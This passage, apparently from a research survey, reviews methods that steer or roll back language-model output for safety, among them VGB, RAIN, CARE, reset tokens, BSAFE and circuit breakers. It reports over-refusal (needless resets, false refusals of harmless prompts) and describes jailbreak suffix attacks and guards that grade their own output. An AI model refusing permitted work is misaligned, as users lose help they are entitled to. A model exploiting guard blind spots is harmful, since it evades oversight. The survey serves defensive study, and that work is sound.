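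In one example, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no *c*, so correct answers should contain *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the software picks *a* at each position with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. An answer of 10,000 letters then contains about 5,240 *a*'s on average, while correct sampling would almost never produce more than 5,200. Errors of at most 10% in each estimate can therefore make the distribution of long answers almost completely different from the correct one.

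In the worst case, a verifier's errors all favour the same answer and multiply. A 1% error at each of 500 steps would then make that answer about 145 times too likely relative to another (1.01^500 ≈ 145). In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

The second example is a verifier that reacts one token late. Its score doesn't depend on the newest token, so it can't help the software choose that token, and the output is the same as without a verifier. But the score shows whether the previous token was a good choice, which is useful if the software can still delete it.

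### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that treats all possible prefixes as a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and the leaves are finished answers. Ordinary decoding only moves away from the root, but VGB takes a random walk that can also move back toward it.

At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2, which is a technical device for the proof. Otherwise it chooses between these moves in proportion to their weights, where V̂ is the verifier's estimate:

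- delete the last token, with weight V̂(prefix)
- add token v, with weight p(v | prefix) × V̂(prefix + v)

The walk therefore tends to step back when the possible next tokens lead to lower estimated values than the current prefix has. Suppose the prefix has an estimated value of 0.5, but the values after one more token average only 0.1, weighted by the model's probabilities. When the walk moves, it deletes a token with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. With a perfect verifier, the average would also be 0.5, so half of the walk's moves in mid-answer would still be deletions.

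This slow progress corrects the errors. The walk enters an overrated prefix too often, but it also steps back out too often, by the same factor. In the long run, the probability of each finished answer depends only on the writing model's own probability for it and its final score. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB can come as close as desired to the correct probabilities if every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value (between half and double, for example) and the scores of finished answers are exact. The estimates don't have to be more accurate for longer answers.

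The number of steps in a run grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. The walk may also be in the middle of an answer when a run ends, so runs have to be repeated, which brings the total to about the cube. A modified version would bring it back to the square. For a 500-token answer, that is still on the order of 250,000 steps, before constant factors, compared with 500 for ordinary decoding. This is far better than generating and rejecting whole answers, which takes exponentially many steps, but far too slow for a chatbot. If the estimates are accurate only on average, the proven limit on steps rises to the fifth power of the length, and the guarantee is only that typical good answers don't become much too rare.

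In the experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first finished answer, which saves time but gives up the guarantee. On the letter task with a trained verifier, VGB came closer to the correct probabilities than sampling without deletions, and its advantage grew with length. When they repeated the Python test-case task with a half-billion-parameter model, VGB reproduced the correct mix of test-case lengths better (an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2), but the number of distinct test cases was about the same.

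In another experiment, the model had to write 32-token English sentences without the letter "e". Masking can enforce this by blocking every token that contains the letter, but the resulting sentences are often awkward. VGB needed no trained verifier here, only a check for the letter and a guess at how often the model would use it. Over a wide range of guesses, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than the masked ones. VGB needed more computation than the simpler methods in most of the experiments. All the experiments used short texts, so they provide little evidence about answers of several thousand tokens.

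### Dropping weak solutions early

A verifier can also save computation when a model works on several solutions at once, because the software can abandon the weak ones. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, tested this on mathematics problems with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Normally the software waits for every candidate to finish its current step, scores them all, and keeps only the best, which then branch into new candidates. Their version scores each candidate after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the step, and only the best finish it.

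Cheshmi and colleagues report 1.4 to 9 times less computation without a loss of accuracy, but their detailed results include substantial losses. These are the accuracies on SAT mathematics questions with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with the computation in brackets (in units of 10¹⁸ operations):

| Writing model and candidates | No early rejection | Rejection after 32 tokens | Rejection after 128 tokens |
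|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 37.1% (1.32) | 30.8% (0.24) | 34.6% (0.21) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 43.1% (80.3) | 42.1% (55.9) | 40.6% (45.9) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 37.9% (2.42) | 41.5% (0.86) | 47.1% (0.49) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 51.4% (190.3) | 50.2% (106.7) | 56.8% (80.0) |

With four candidates and rejection after 32 tokens, Llama used less than a fifth of the computation but lost 6.3 points of accuracy. Qwen usually became more accurate. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that Qwen writes long, exploratory solutions, so dropping the weak ones makes room for new attempts. Waiting longer before rejecting can lower accuracy. With Llama, four candidates and a smaller reward model, accuracy fell from 40.4% to 38.5% when rejection came after 64 tokens, and to 32.2% when it came after 128.

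They also prove a limit on the risk of dropping the best of N candidates. If the best candidate's expected early score is at least Δ above every other candidate's, and σ measures the noise, the probability is at most

(N − 1) × exp(−Δ²/4σ²)

This bound is reassuring only if the gap is large. With four candidates and a gap equal to the noise, the formula gives 2.3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The gap must be four times the noise for the bound to fall to 5.5%. The proof also relies on early scores ranking the candidates correctly on average, and it defines the best candidate as the one with the highest final score from the reward model, which may not be a correct solution.

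More recent work applies the idea to much longer reasoning. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of choosing which solutions to drop after 2,048 tokens and finds that trained scorers beat untrained ones. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) uses a verifier that reads the writing model's internal activations at the end of each step. On one competition problem, the model's wrong solutions averaged 42,500 tokens and its correct ones 35,300, so dropping a wrong solution there saves more tokens than dropping an average one.

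Early rejection needs to work better than the simpler option of starting fewer answers and finishing them all. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares the two. Its method starts six answers, keeps the two that a probe scores highest after 80 tokens, and uses the same probe to choose between the finished answers. The early choices were better than chance, and the final accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 40.6% for finishing three answers and choosing among them with the probe. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.2, and by the paper's count the method would generate slightly more text, 868 tokens per question instead of 814.

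## Rewinding a few words and trying again: RAIN and CARE

A chatbot usually writes one answer at a time, so if the software discards a bad answer, the user gets nothing. RAIN (2023) and CARE (September 2025) instead delete a short stretch of text and have the model write it again. Both handle ordinary prose, where no formal rule defines what is acceptable. RAIN has the writing model evaluate its own draft, while CARE uses a guard model to flag a problem before the writing model critiques its own text. In both, the software around the model deletes the text, whereas the next section covers models that learn to trigger the deletion themselves.

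### A search through possible drafts

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), short for "rewindable auto-regressive inference", is meant to make a model safer without training it or using a reward model. The method works with short runs of tokens, called token sets, and explores several continuations before committing to one.

The model first proposes several token sets that could come next. The software picks one, then picks among the continuations it has already tried after that one, and so on until it reaches text it has not yet explored. Each time, it takes the token set X with the highest

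v(X) + c × p(X) × √N / (1 + n(X))

Here v(X) is the average score of the drafts that went through X, p(X) is the probability the model assigns to X, n(X) is the number of earlier visits to X, and N is the total number of visits to X and its alternatives. The second term is an exploration bonus that favours token sets with high probability but few visits. Li and colleagues set c to 2.

Suppose token set A has a probability of 0.6 and an average score of −0.5 after four visits, while B has a probability of 0.1, no visits and a starting value of 0. A's total is −0.5 + 0.48 = −0.02 and B's is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. The search therefore tries B, although the model gives A six times the probability. If the draft that continues from B then gets the worst possible score, −1, B's total falls to −0.78, A's rises to 0.04, and the search returns to A.

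To score a draft, the software shows it to the model and asks whether the assistant's response is harmful. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1. The model answers by choosing A or B, and models sometimes prefer one letter whatever it stands for, so the software asks twice, with the options swapped, and averages the two scores. A model that always picks A gets an average of 0, which is uninformative but doesn't bias the search.

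The software uses the score to update the value of every token set leading to the draft. It also applies part of the score to alternatives with a similar meaning, so a bad draft lowers their value too. The model then proposes continuations of the draft, and the software rewinds to the starting point for another round. Once the most visited token set has a high enough value, or the rounds run out, the software permanently adds that token set to the answer and starts a new search from there.

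The value v is the same quantity that a value function estimates in reward-guided search. RAIN estimates it from scratch for each answer, using drafts that the model has written and judged.

### What self-judgement achieved

On sensitive questions from HH-RLHF, RAIN raised a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's share of harmless answers from 82.2% to 97.0%, as judged by GPT-4. Li and colleagues report that helpfulness held up in large models and fell slightly in small ones. The search made answers take 4.4 times as long with the 30-billion-parameter model and 3.8 times as long with LLaMA-2 70B.

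Ten people also judged answers from LLaMA-2 13B. They rated 89.5% harmless without RAIN and 96.6% with it. GPT-4's figures were slightly higher, at 91.1% and 98.3%, but the gain was almost the same.

The models differed greatly in how well they could recognise harm:

| Model | Accuracy of its own verdicts | Harmless answers without RAIN | Harmless answers with RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
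| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 97.0% |

An accuracy of 52% is barely better than a coin toss, but the two smallest models gained about five points. Each value is an average over several drafts, so some of the mistakes cancel out. LLaMA 7B still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

Guiding the search also worked much better than choosing among finished answers. When LLaMA 30B wrote 500 complete answers to each question and chose the one it rated highest, 88.1% of the chosen answers were harmless. The same method did not improve LLaMA 7B's results. Li and colleagues think there are too many possible answers for random attempts to find the good ones.

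RAIN also helped against jailbreaks that add a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. With strings tailored to each model, the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 19% for Vicuna 33B, but only from 86% to 72% for Vicuna 7B. The attack was designed to beat ordinary decoding. Li and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to fool the model's judgment of its own draft, and they don't claim that RAIN would withstand them.

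### CARE's hidden buffer

RAIN searches before every token set, even for a harmless request such as a soup recipe. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) intervenes only when a guard model flags the answer.

The software holds the latest 40 tokens in a buffer and shows the user only what comes before them. After every 20 new tokens, the guard model reads the question and the whole answer so far, including the buffer, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. Each token therefore goes through two checks before the user sees it.

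After an unsafe verdict, the software deletes all 40 tokens in the buffer, no matter where the unsafe text began. It must also remove their entries from the KV cache, where the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If those entries remained, they would still influence the next token. Removing them returns the model to its state before it wrote the 40 tokens.

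The model then refills the buffer and the guard checks it again. After five failed attempts, the software lets the answer continue anyway, so CARE can't guarantee a safe answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could refuse at this point instead.

Sampling again with the same settings is the simplest way to refill the buffer, but it helps only slightly. In the tests, 12.28% of answers were harmful without any intervention, compared with 10.06% with up to five fresh samples. Because the question and the start of the answer are unchanged, the model tends to continue in a similar way.

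Hu and colleagues therefore use a method they call introspection. The software shows the model the question and the rejected text, warns that the text may have been inappropriate, and asks for a short self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The software cuts the criticism off at 40 tokens and puts it at the start of the empty buffer, and the model continues from there. The model only has to react to harm that the guard has already detected. Theron's experiments with inserted confidence scores suggest that reacting is easier than detecting.

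The criticism stays in the answer, where the user can read it and it influences everything that follows. The process is visible in Hu and colleagues' own examples, although they call it invisible to the user. When someone asked how to find out where a girl he liked lived, the model apologised three times in one answer for things it had just written, some of which were no longer in the text.

### Subtracting a badly behaved model

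They compared introspection with contrastive decoding, which changes the probabilities of the next token. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, invented it to make prose less repetitive. It runs a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" side by side, and favours tokens with a high value of

log p_expert(v) − log p_amateur(v)

Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so the subtraction makes these faults less common. But small models also predict many easy tokens correctly. The word "unicorn" consists of two tokens, and after the first, both models give the second a probability of about 0.99. The difference is then close to zero, and a much worse token can score higher. In another example, a nonsensical token got a very high score even though the expert gave it a probability of three in a billion, because the amateur gave it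 an even lower one. The original method therefore considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the expert's top token, which leaves one candidate after the first token of "unicorn".

For this to improve safety, the amateur has to be a model that behaves badly. Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the expert and an "uncensored" version of the same model as the amateur, with instructions to obey every command and ignore moral and legal limits. Their formula subtracts α times the amateur's raw scores from the expert's and leaves out the protection against implausible tokens. Since one model is a retrained copy of the other, their scores for ordinary words should be similar and largely cancel out at α = 1, which may explain much of the damage in the results.

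### Intervening only after an alarm

Hu and colleagues ran these tests on BeaverTails, a collection of questions for measuring safety. Quality is the win rate against GPT-4o's answers, as judged by GPT-4o, so 50 means equally good. The first row of the table shows contrastive decoding on every token, with α = 1. In the other rows, the software intervened only after an alarm.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait in tokens |
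|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| New sample | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.2 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.7 |
| Fixed apology, no self-criticism | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.2 |
| Introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.1 |

Constant contrastive decoding cut harmful answers by almost half, but GPT-4o's answers won nearly every comparison against its output. Only about one answer in eight had needed any change, yet the quality of the answers that were already harmless fell from 64.5 to almost zero. When the same method ran only after an alarm, it left most of the harmless text alone and quality stayed near 50. Running ARGS only when triggered, instead of constantly, also reduced harmful answers from 11.59% to 6.59% and raised quality from 53.12 to 56.20.

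Introspection is better than triggered contrastive decoding on quality, but the difference between 4.53% and 4.57% is too small to mean anything. A fixed apology with no self-criticism already brought the rate down to 6.09%, so much of the effect comes from simply changing the subject mid-sentence.

Constant intervention doesn't have to perform as badly as the collapse to 0.01 suggests. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) also applied contrastive decoding to every token, but used the same model under a reversed system prompt as the amateur. Safety scores rose by up to 13.98 points, and the score on a general test of answer quality rose by 5.96. CARE's result is therefore evidence against a strong contrast with a particular amateur, and a gentler constant method may work well.

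There is still a good argument for waiting for an alarm before intervening, because an answer that sets off no alarm comes out just as the model would have written it, whereas a constant method affects every answer. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) points out that a fixed contrast makes refusals either more likely or less likely on all questions, so it can't reduce needless refusals and keep the necessary ones. The drawback of waiting is that CARE depends entirely on its guard and never intervenes if a jailbreak gets past it.

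Hu and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, in which the first alarm switches contrastive decoding on for the rest of the answer and the guard stops checking. At α = 1, this version produced fewer harmful answers than the full version (3.54%), but their quality was lower (45.41). The average wait fell to 40 tokens, presumably because new text no longer has to be held in a buffer. Without further checks, contrastive decoding has to be strong enough to work the first time, and at α = 0.75 this version produced more harmful answers than the full one (9.57% against 7.32%).

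### A longer buffer or more attempts

Every user waits for the first buffer to fill, and every rollback adds another buffer's worth of waiting:

wait = buffer size × (1 + number of rollbacks)

With a 40-token buffer, an average wait of 57 tokens implies 0.43 rollbacks per answer. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits a little over a second in total.

This figure counts only tokens, not the time the guard needs. In these tests the guard had 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the writing model. For a 400-token answer it runs 20 times, and if it starts from the beginning each time, it reads 4,200 tokens of answer text in total. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that classifies each new token without rereading the earlier ones. Its processing time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, while that of a conventional guard that rereads the text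 every 32 tokens grows faster.

An operator who can accept more delay can lengthen the buffer or allow more attempts. Hu and colleagues tested both with introspection. In one series they allowed a single attempt and lengthened the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens. In the other they kept the buffer at 20 tokens and raised the limit from 1 attempt to 28. With more attempts, the rate of harmful answers soon levelled off at around 4.5%. With longer buffers, it kept falling, to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. Quality gradually declined in both series.

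A likely reason is that a short rewind often doesn't go back far enough. If the answer went wrong 50 tokens ago, all 28 attempts start after that point. Botta and colleagues saw the same pattern with brackets, where deleting six tokens at a time repaired far more strings than deleting two. CARE's guard is also likely to react late, because it is instructed to ignore vague or very short instances of harm, and a harmful passage is usually both when it begins.

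The 1% looks less impressive given the number of rollbacks it took. With a buffer of at most 60 tokens, an average wait of 120 tokens means an average of at least one rollback per answer, although seven out of eight answers were harmless to begin with. Either the guard repeatedly flagged the same few answers, or it often interrupted harmless ones. Hu and colleagues don't report a false-stop rate, so it is unclear which. A false stop in CARE does fairly little harm because the answer continues, but the user gets an unnecessary apology.

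Rewinding by a fixed number of tokens also cuts sentences at arbitrary points. *SentGuard* fills its buffer with whole sentences and checks each one before releasing it. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) rewinds to the end of the last complete claim, which it recognises by a high probability of a full stop or line break. It erases only the stored results for the rejected claim. Producing an answer this way took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when the guard also kept its stored results for the approved claims. Writing ten answers and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds and left more risk.

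Kang and colleagues also present a theorem that the basic form of their method reproduces the writing model's own distribution over the answers that the guard accepts. This can't be right in general, because the software rewrites only the rejected claim. An approved opening that rarely leads to an acceptable answer therefore appears too often, and masks distort the output for the same reason.

Rewinding can also repair reasoning. In *REWIND* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that went back and revised its work beat a single attempt by a model ten times its size on four of five benchmarks.

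### When the guard is also the judge

CARE's main results come from one writing model and one dataset, and software did all the judging. The biggest weakness is that the same classifier, HarmBench-Llama-2-13b-cls, served as both the guard and the judge of harm. If it misses a certain kind of harm, it neither flags that harm during writing nor counts it in the results. The 4.53% therefore mostly measures how often CARE failed its own guard's check.

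The comparison with constant contrastive decoding is also unfair, because that method never had access to the judge's verdicts. The difference in quality doesn't have this problem, since GPT-4o judged it. C-SafeGen has the same problem because its mathematical limit on risk applies to a guard model's score, so a harmful answer that the guard classifies as safe counts as safe.

An apology could also influence a judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, put a sentence of apology in front of answers and otherwise left them unchanged. GPT-4o should have rated the two versions equally safe, but it preferred the one with the apology by a net 83 percentage points. When the answers came from two different models, which is more realistic, the apology shifted the result by 13 points. They didn't test CARE's classifier, and CARE's apologies come in the middle of an answer. One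 of CARE's own tests is also evidence against this explanation. When the self-criticism began with "...wait" instead of an apology, the rate of harmful answers was 4.44%, practically the same as with the apology.

A second test, in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, addresses part of the problem. It comes from the same company but uses a different writing model (Qwen3-4B), a new guard, and two other models as judges of safety. With CARE, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judge and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to the other. Quality rose from 50.0 to 66.4, and the average wait was 70 tokens. This is better evidence that CARE works than the original experiment. However, the measured share of safe answers depends heavily on the judge, and the two judges' figures for the same answers differed by ten points even with CARE.

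CARE did less well when the model reasoned at length before answering. The first judge found only 72.0% of answers safe, up from 43.8%, and the wait rose to 101 tokens. Late alarms may be part of the reason. In a separate test on answers that included reasoning, the new guard detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in only about two thirds of cases. In the remaining cases, a 40-token buffer is too short, because the text that should be removed has already left the buffer when the guard raises the alarm.

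Rewinding has also failed outright in video generation. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) describes an attempt to continue a video after removing a harmful segment. The software went back to the state before the segment and generated it again, steering it away from the harmful content. It also recomputed the stored results for the preceding segments, since these still reflected the original request. The paper instead recommends withholding the segment and ending the stream.

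## Training the model to break off its own answer: reset tokens and circuit breakers

CARE needs a guard model to flag harmful text and separate software to set how much text is deleted. Training can build both functions into the writing model. The model can learn to emit a special token that makes the software delete text, or training can alter the internal states that produce harmful text so that the model can't continue it. In both cases the operator runs only one model.

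### A token that discards the whole answer

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to use a reset token, which they can emit at any point in an answer. The software then discards everything the model wrote before the token, and the user gets only what comes after it. In one example, a user asked for a manifesto urging workers to commit violence. A model without the token wrote it. The trained model wrote "Sure,", then the reset token, and then asked the user to explain the aim in a non-violent way.

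The method assumes that harm is easier to recognise in a text than to prevent in advance. Users can phrase a harmful request in more ways than safety training covers.

The user no longer sees the discarded text, but it stays in the model's context while the model writes the second answer. Zhang and colleagues think keeping it there can help the model write a safer second answer. CARE, by contrast, also removes the rejected text from the model's state.

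This design makes streaming awkward because the model can reset at any point. If the software holds back the latest 40 tokens, the user will not notice a reset at token 30, but will already have seen 260 tokens of the discarded answer if the reset comes at token 300.

### Learning when a reset is needed

The training data came from HH-RLHF. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, to keep only the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. This removed about 90% of the pairs and left 1,367. They added 12,260 pairs of ordinary conversation. In an early trial with equal shares of safety and ordinary pairs, the model became much less helpful and hardly any safer.

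In the first stage, the model learns by imitation. The software cuts the unsafe answer at random places until Llama Guard 2 classifies the opening as unsafe. If the cut came too early, the opening would contain no sign of harm and the model would learn to reset on innocent text. If it came too late, the model would learn to waste tokens. Training then minimises

loss = −log p(reset + safe answer | prompt + unsafe prefix) − log p(safe answer | prompt)

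The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe opening, and the second trains it to answer safely from the start. The unsafe prefix appears only as a condition, to the right of the bar. If the loss also rewarded predicting the prefix, the model would learn to write unsafe openings.

The second stage uses DPO on two kinds of pairs:

- An unsafe prefix followed by a reset and a safe answer is better than the complete unsafe answer.
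- A safe answer is better than its own opening followed by a reset and an unsafe answer.

The two texts in each pair start with the same words. DPO compares their probabilities, so the shared opening cancels out and training affects only what comes next. Training makes a reset more likely after an unsafe opening and less likely after a safe one.

However, the rejected text in the second kind of pair both resets needlessly and then turns harmful. No pair penalises a reset from one safe answer to another. Zhang and colleagues mention such pairs but didn't try them.

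### Fewer harmful answers, many needless resets

The tests used greedy decoding on 1,033 harmful prompts from four collections. MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary conversations on a ten-point scale.

| Model and training | Answers with a reset | Unsafe answers | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, both stages without resets | – | 5.2% | 6.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, resets, imitation only | 0.2% | 4.8% | 6.82 |
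| Llama-3-8B, resets, both stages | 49.9% | 1.5% | 7.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, both stages without resets | – | 10.8% | 5.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, resets, imitation only | 2.4% | 9.0% | 4.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, resets, both stages | 60.6% | 6.1% | 4.96 |

After imitation training alone, the models almost never used the reset token. Preference training made resets common and cut Llama's unsafe answers from about 50 to 15. In their 2025 abstract, Zhang and colleagues give Llama's starting rate as 6.1% and call the trained model four times safer. But in the published version's table, 6.1% is Gemma's rate after reset training. Llama's baseline is 5.2% (5.3% without DPO), which makes the trained model about three and a half times safer.

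The advantage grew when the models sampled their answers at random. The Llama model without resets then gave unsafe answers to 14.4% of prompts, compared with 2.8% for the model with resets. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to every prompt, the model without resets gave at least one unsafe answer for 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the model with resets. Resets also made deliberate jailbreaks less successful, though Zhang and colleagues consider all their models far from adequately robust.

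Llama Guard 2 filtered the training data, chose the unsafe prefixes and then judged the results, so these figures have the same weakness as CARE's.

About half of Llama's answers contained a reset, although the version without resets answered only 5% of prompts unsafely. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since a model that can reset may start more answers badly. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets were needless. In one case, the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. A needless reset does little harm, because it only delays the answer. In tests on ordinary tasks, the models almost never reset.

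### Setting how readily the model resets

On the harmful prompts, resets added about a second to the average wait for the first lasting token. Useful tokens per second fell by about 12%. An operator can reduce both slowdowns with a logit bias, a number added to a token's raw score before the model turns the scores into probabilities. A bias of b multiplies the token's odds by e^b, so a bias of −5 divides the odds of a reset by about 148. This lowers a 50% probability of a reset to 0.7%, but a 99.99% probability only to 98.5%.

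The bias therefore suppresses the doubtful resets first. At −5, the model regained most of its lost speed and stayed about as safe, so most of the resets the bias prevented were probably needless. At −20, about 3% of the model's answers were unsafe, which is twice the rate with no bias but still below the 5.2% for the model without reset training. A bias of −20 divides the odds of a reset by nearly 500 million and should prevent almost all of them, so preference training had probably made the first drafts safer as well.

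The logit bias serves the same purpose as the alarm threshold of a separate monitor. The operator can change the bias at any time without retraining the model.

### Going back only part of the way

Discarding the whole answer makes sense when the request is harmful. But a model can also slip while answering a harmless request, for instance by adding one offensive comment to several pages of working code. At 50 tokens per second, a model that resets at token 900 needs 18 seconds to get back to the same point, and the new draft may contain another slip. Replacing only the last 20 tokens takes less than half a second.

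Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to replace only the bad passage. The model emits a token that announces a correction, copies out the passage to show which words to remove, emits a second token and writes a replacement. Each safety policy, such as those on racism and sexism, can have its own tokens, and the operator can give each its own logit bias. A medical researcher could switch off the rule against medical information and keep the rest.

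In a test of recovery on 100 answers that had turned harmful partway through, an ordinary 9-billion-parameter Gemma model failed in 52% of cases, a version trained to reset failed in 45%, and a version trained with BSAFE failed in 9%. The comparison is biased towards BSAFE, because its training examples had the same form as the test, and the reset version followed a related method instead of using Zhang's token. BSAFE hardly changed the model's scores on two mathematics benchmarks.

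Copying the bad passage is slow because the model has to write it twice. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025) replaces the copy with a number. The model emits one token for the category of the violation and another for how many tokens to delete, then continues from the last good word. This saved an average of 73 tokens per correction, or about 1.5 seconds at 50 tokens per second. As with the reset token, the software deletes the passage from the user's text but doesn't change the model's internal state. A small hidden buffer is enough for streaming if the bad passages are short.

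The new work also revealed a drawback of BSAFE that the mathematics scores had not shown. When Gemini 2.0 compared answers to general questions, a model trained on BSAFE's kind of data beat an ordinary model in only 28.2% of the comparisons. Sel and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, in which another model had made up both the questions and the answers, often generic ones.

Their own examples start with good answers from the model they want to train. They insert a harmful passage at a plausible place, so they know exactly how many tokens the model should delete and how the answer should continue. With this data the model won 49.4% of comparisons, practically a draw. (Their printed formula leaves the inserted passage out of the text that the model sees before the deletion command. This is presumably a slip, since the model would otherwise learn to delete good text.)

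### Rewards for a good repair

After imitation training on 300,000 examples, the model practises on its own mistakes. It writes complete answers, and another language model, the critic, looks for violations and assigns a reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe answer without a deletion | +1 |
| Unsafe answer without a deletion | −1 |
| Harmful passage deleted, good continuation | +1 |
| Harmful passage deleted, unsafe or poor continuation | −0.2 |
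| Harmless passage deleted | −0.5 |

This penalises needless deletions directly, which Zhang's pairs did not. The rewards also imply a threshold for when to delete. Suppose a passage is harmful with probability q, the rest of the answer is safe, and the model always repairs well. The average reward is then q − 0.5(1 − q) for deleting the passage and (1 − q) − q for leaving it in place, so deletion has the higher average reward when q is above 43%. If only half the repairs succeed, the threshold rises to 52%. A repaired answer earns the same reward as one that was safe from the start, so the rewards do little to discourage slips that the model can reliably repair.

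Sel and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on harmful questions from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations. Ordinary models gave harmful answers to 24% to 28% of the questions. This fell to 14% to 17% after imitation training and 1% to 2% after reinforcement learning.

To find out how much the deletions contributed, the researchers prevented a trained model from emitting the deletion tokens. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. Safer first drafts therefore account for about 6 points of the 23-point reduction, and deletions for the other 17. When the researchers blocked the tokens only in the middle of answers, the rate was 7%, so part of the benefit comes from correcting answers that go wrong partway through.

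Even with a critic that was right 82% of the time instead of 98%, the models gave harmful answers to only 2% to 4% of the questions. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 0.3 points of the ordinary model's. But Sel and colleagues don't report the false-stop rate, meaning how often the trained models delete harmless text.

Other recent methods teach the model to recover without deleting text. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A guard model finds where the reasoning becomes unsafe, and the software stores the text up to that point. Later training runs start from the stored text and reward the model for returning to safe reasoning. *SafeRI* (2026), made for models that also process images, trains the model to break off with a sentence such as "I should stop here" and continue safely. Its training examples place this sentence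 just before the first clearly risky token. In use, the risk score at one token can affect only the next token.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the model so that harmful text disrupts its own generation. There is no special token and no outside software. They use one set of harmful texts and one of harmless texts, including ordinary conversations and, for Llama, extra refusals. They then compare the internal activations of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original:

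loss = a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b × ‖g − g′‖

Here h and h′ are the activations of the original and the trained model on harmful text, and g and g′ are their activations on harmless text. The cosine is 1 if h and h′ point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes h′ away from the direction of h until the two are at right angles, and the maximum with 0 removes any reward for going further. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were.

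Training starts with nearly all the weight on the first term and ends with the two terms weighted equally. For Llama-3-8B, a falls from 10 to 5 while b rises from 0 to 5. Zou and colleagues applied the first term at two of the network's layers, and training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

When the trained model starts to write something harmful, its activations no longer produce the harmful continuation, and the text becomes incoherent or turns into a refusal. A circuit breaker requires no extra computation while the model is writing. But it is not a monitor in the usual sense, because it produces no verdict that an operator could record or adjust. It also can't remove words the model has already written.

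Fluency hardly suffered in ordinary conversation. Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral-7B's from 7.60 to 7.53. The output becomes incoherent when the circuit breaker triggers. A broken-off answer may contain no recognisable refusal, so Zou and colleagues had to measure perplexity as well as search for typical phrases to count refusals. They suggest that training could instead steer the activations towards a refusal or the end of the answer, but left this for later work.

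On direct harmful requests, Llama's compliance rate fell from 12.4% to 1.2%, and Mistral's from 57.8% to 4.9%. On 500 harmless requests from real users, refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. This kind of false stop is worse than a needless reset because the user may get gibberish instead of a second answer.

Zou and colleagues also tried a probe that reads the original model's activations at every token and replaces the answer with a refusal when it detects harm. They set its threshold so that Llama refused the same 6.2% of harmless requests. With the better of two probes, Llama still complied with 5.8% of the direct harmful requests, compared with 1.2% for circuit breakers, but the probe gave the user a readable message. A probe can also detect when a circuit breaker has triggered and end the answer cleanly.

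### Later tests of circuit breakers

Later tests were less favourable. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) concluded in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original evaluation may have overestimated the method's robustness. Sel and colleagues, who were testing a competing method, found that models with circuit breakers still gave harmful answers to 17–21% of the LMSYS questions.

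False refusals are the other problem. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, adapted circuit breakers to conversations with several turns. Knowledge and mathematics scores changed by less than a point, but Llama-3-8B refused far more harmless prompts from four collections designed to reveal this fault:

| Collection | Original model | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
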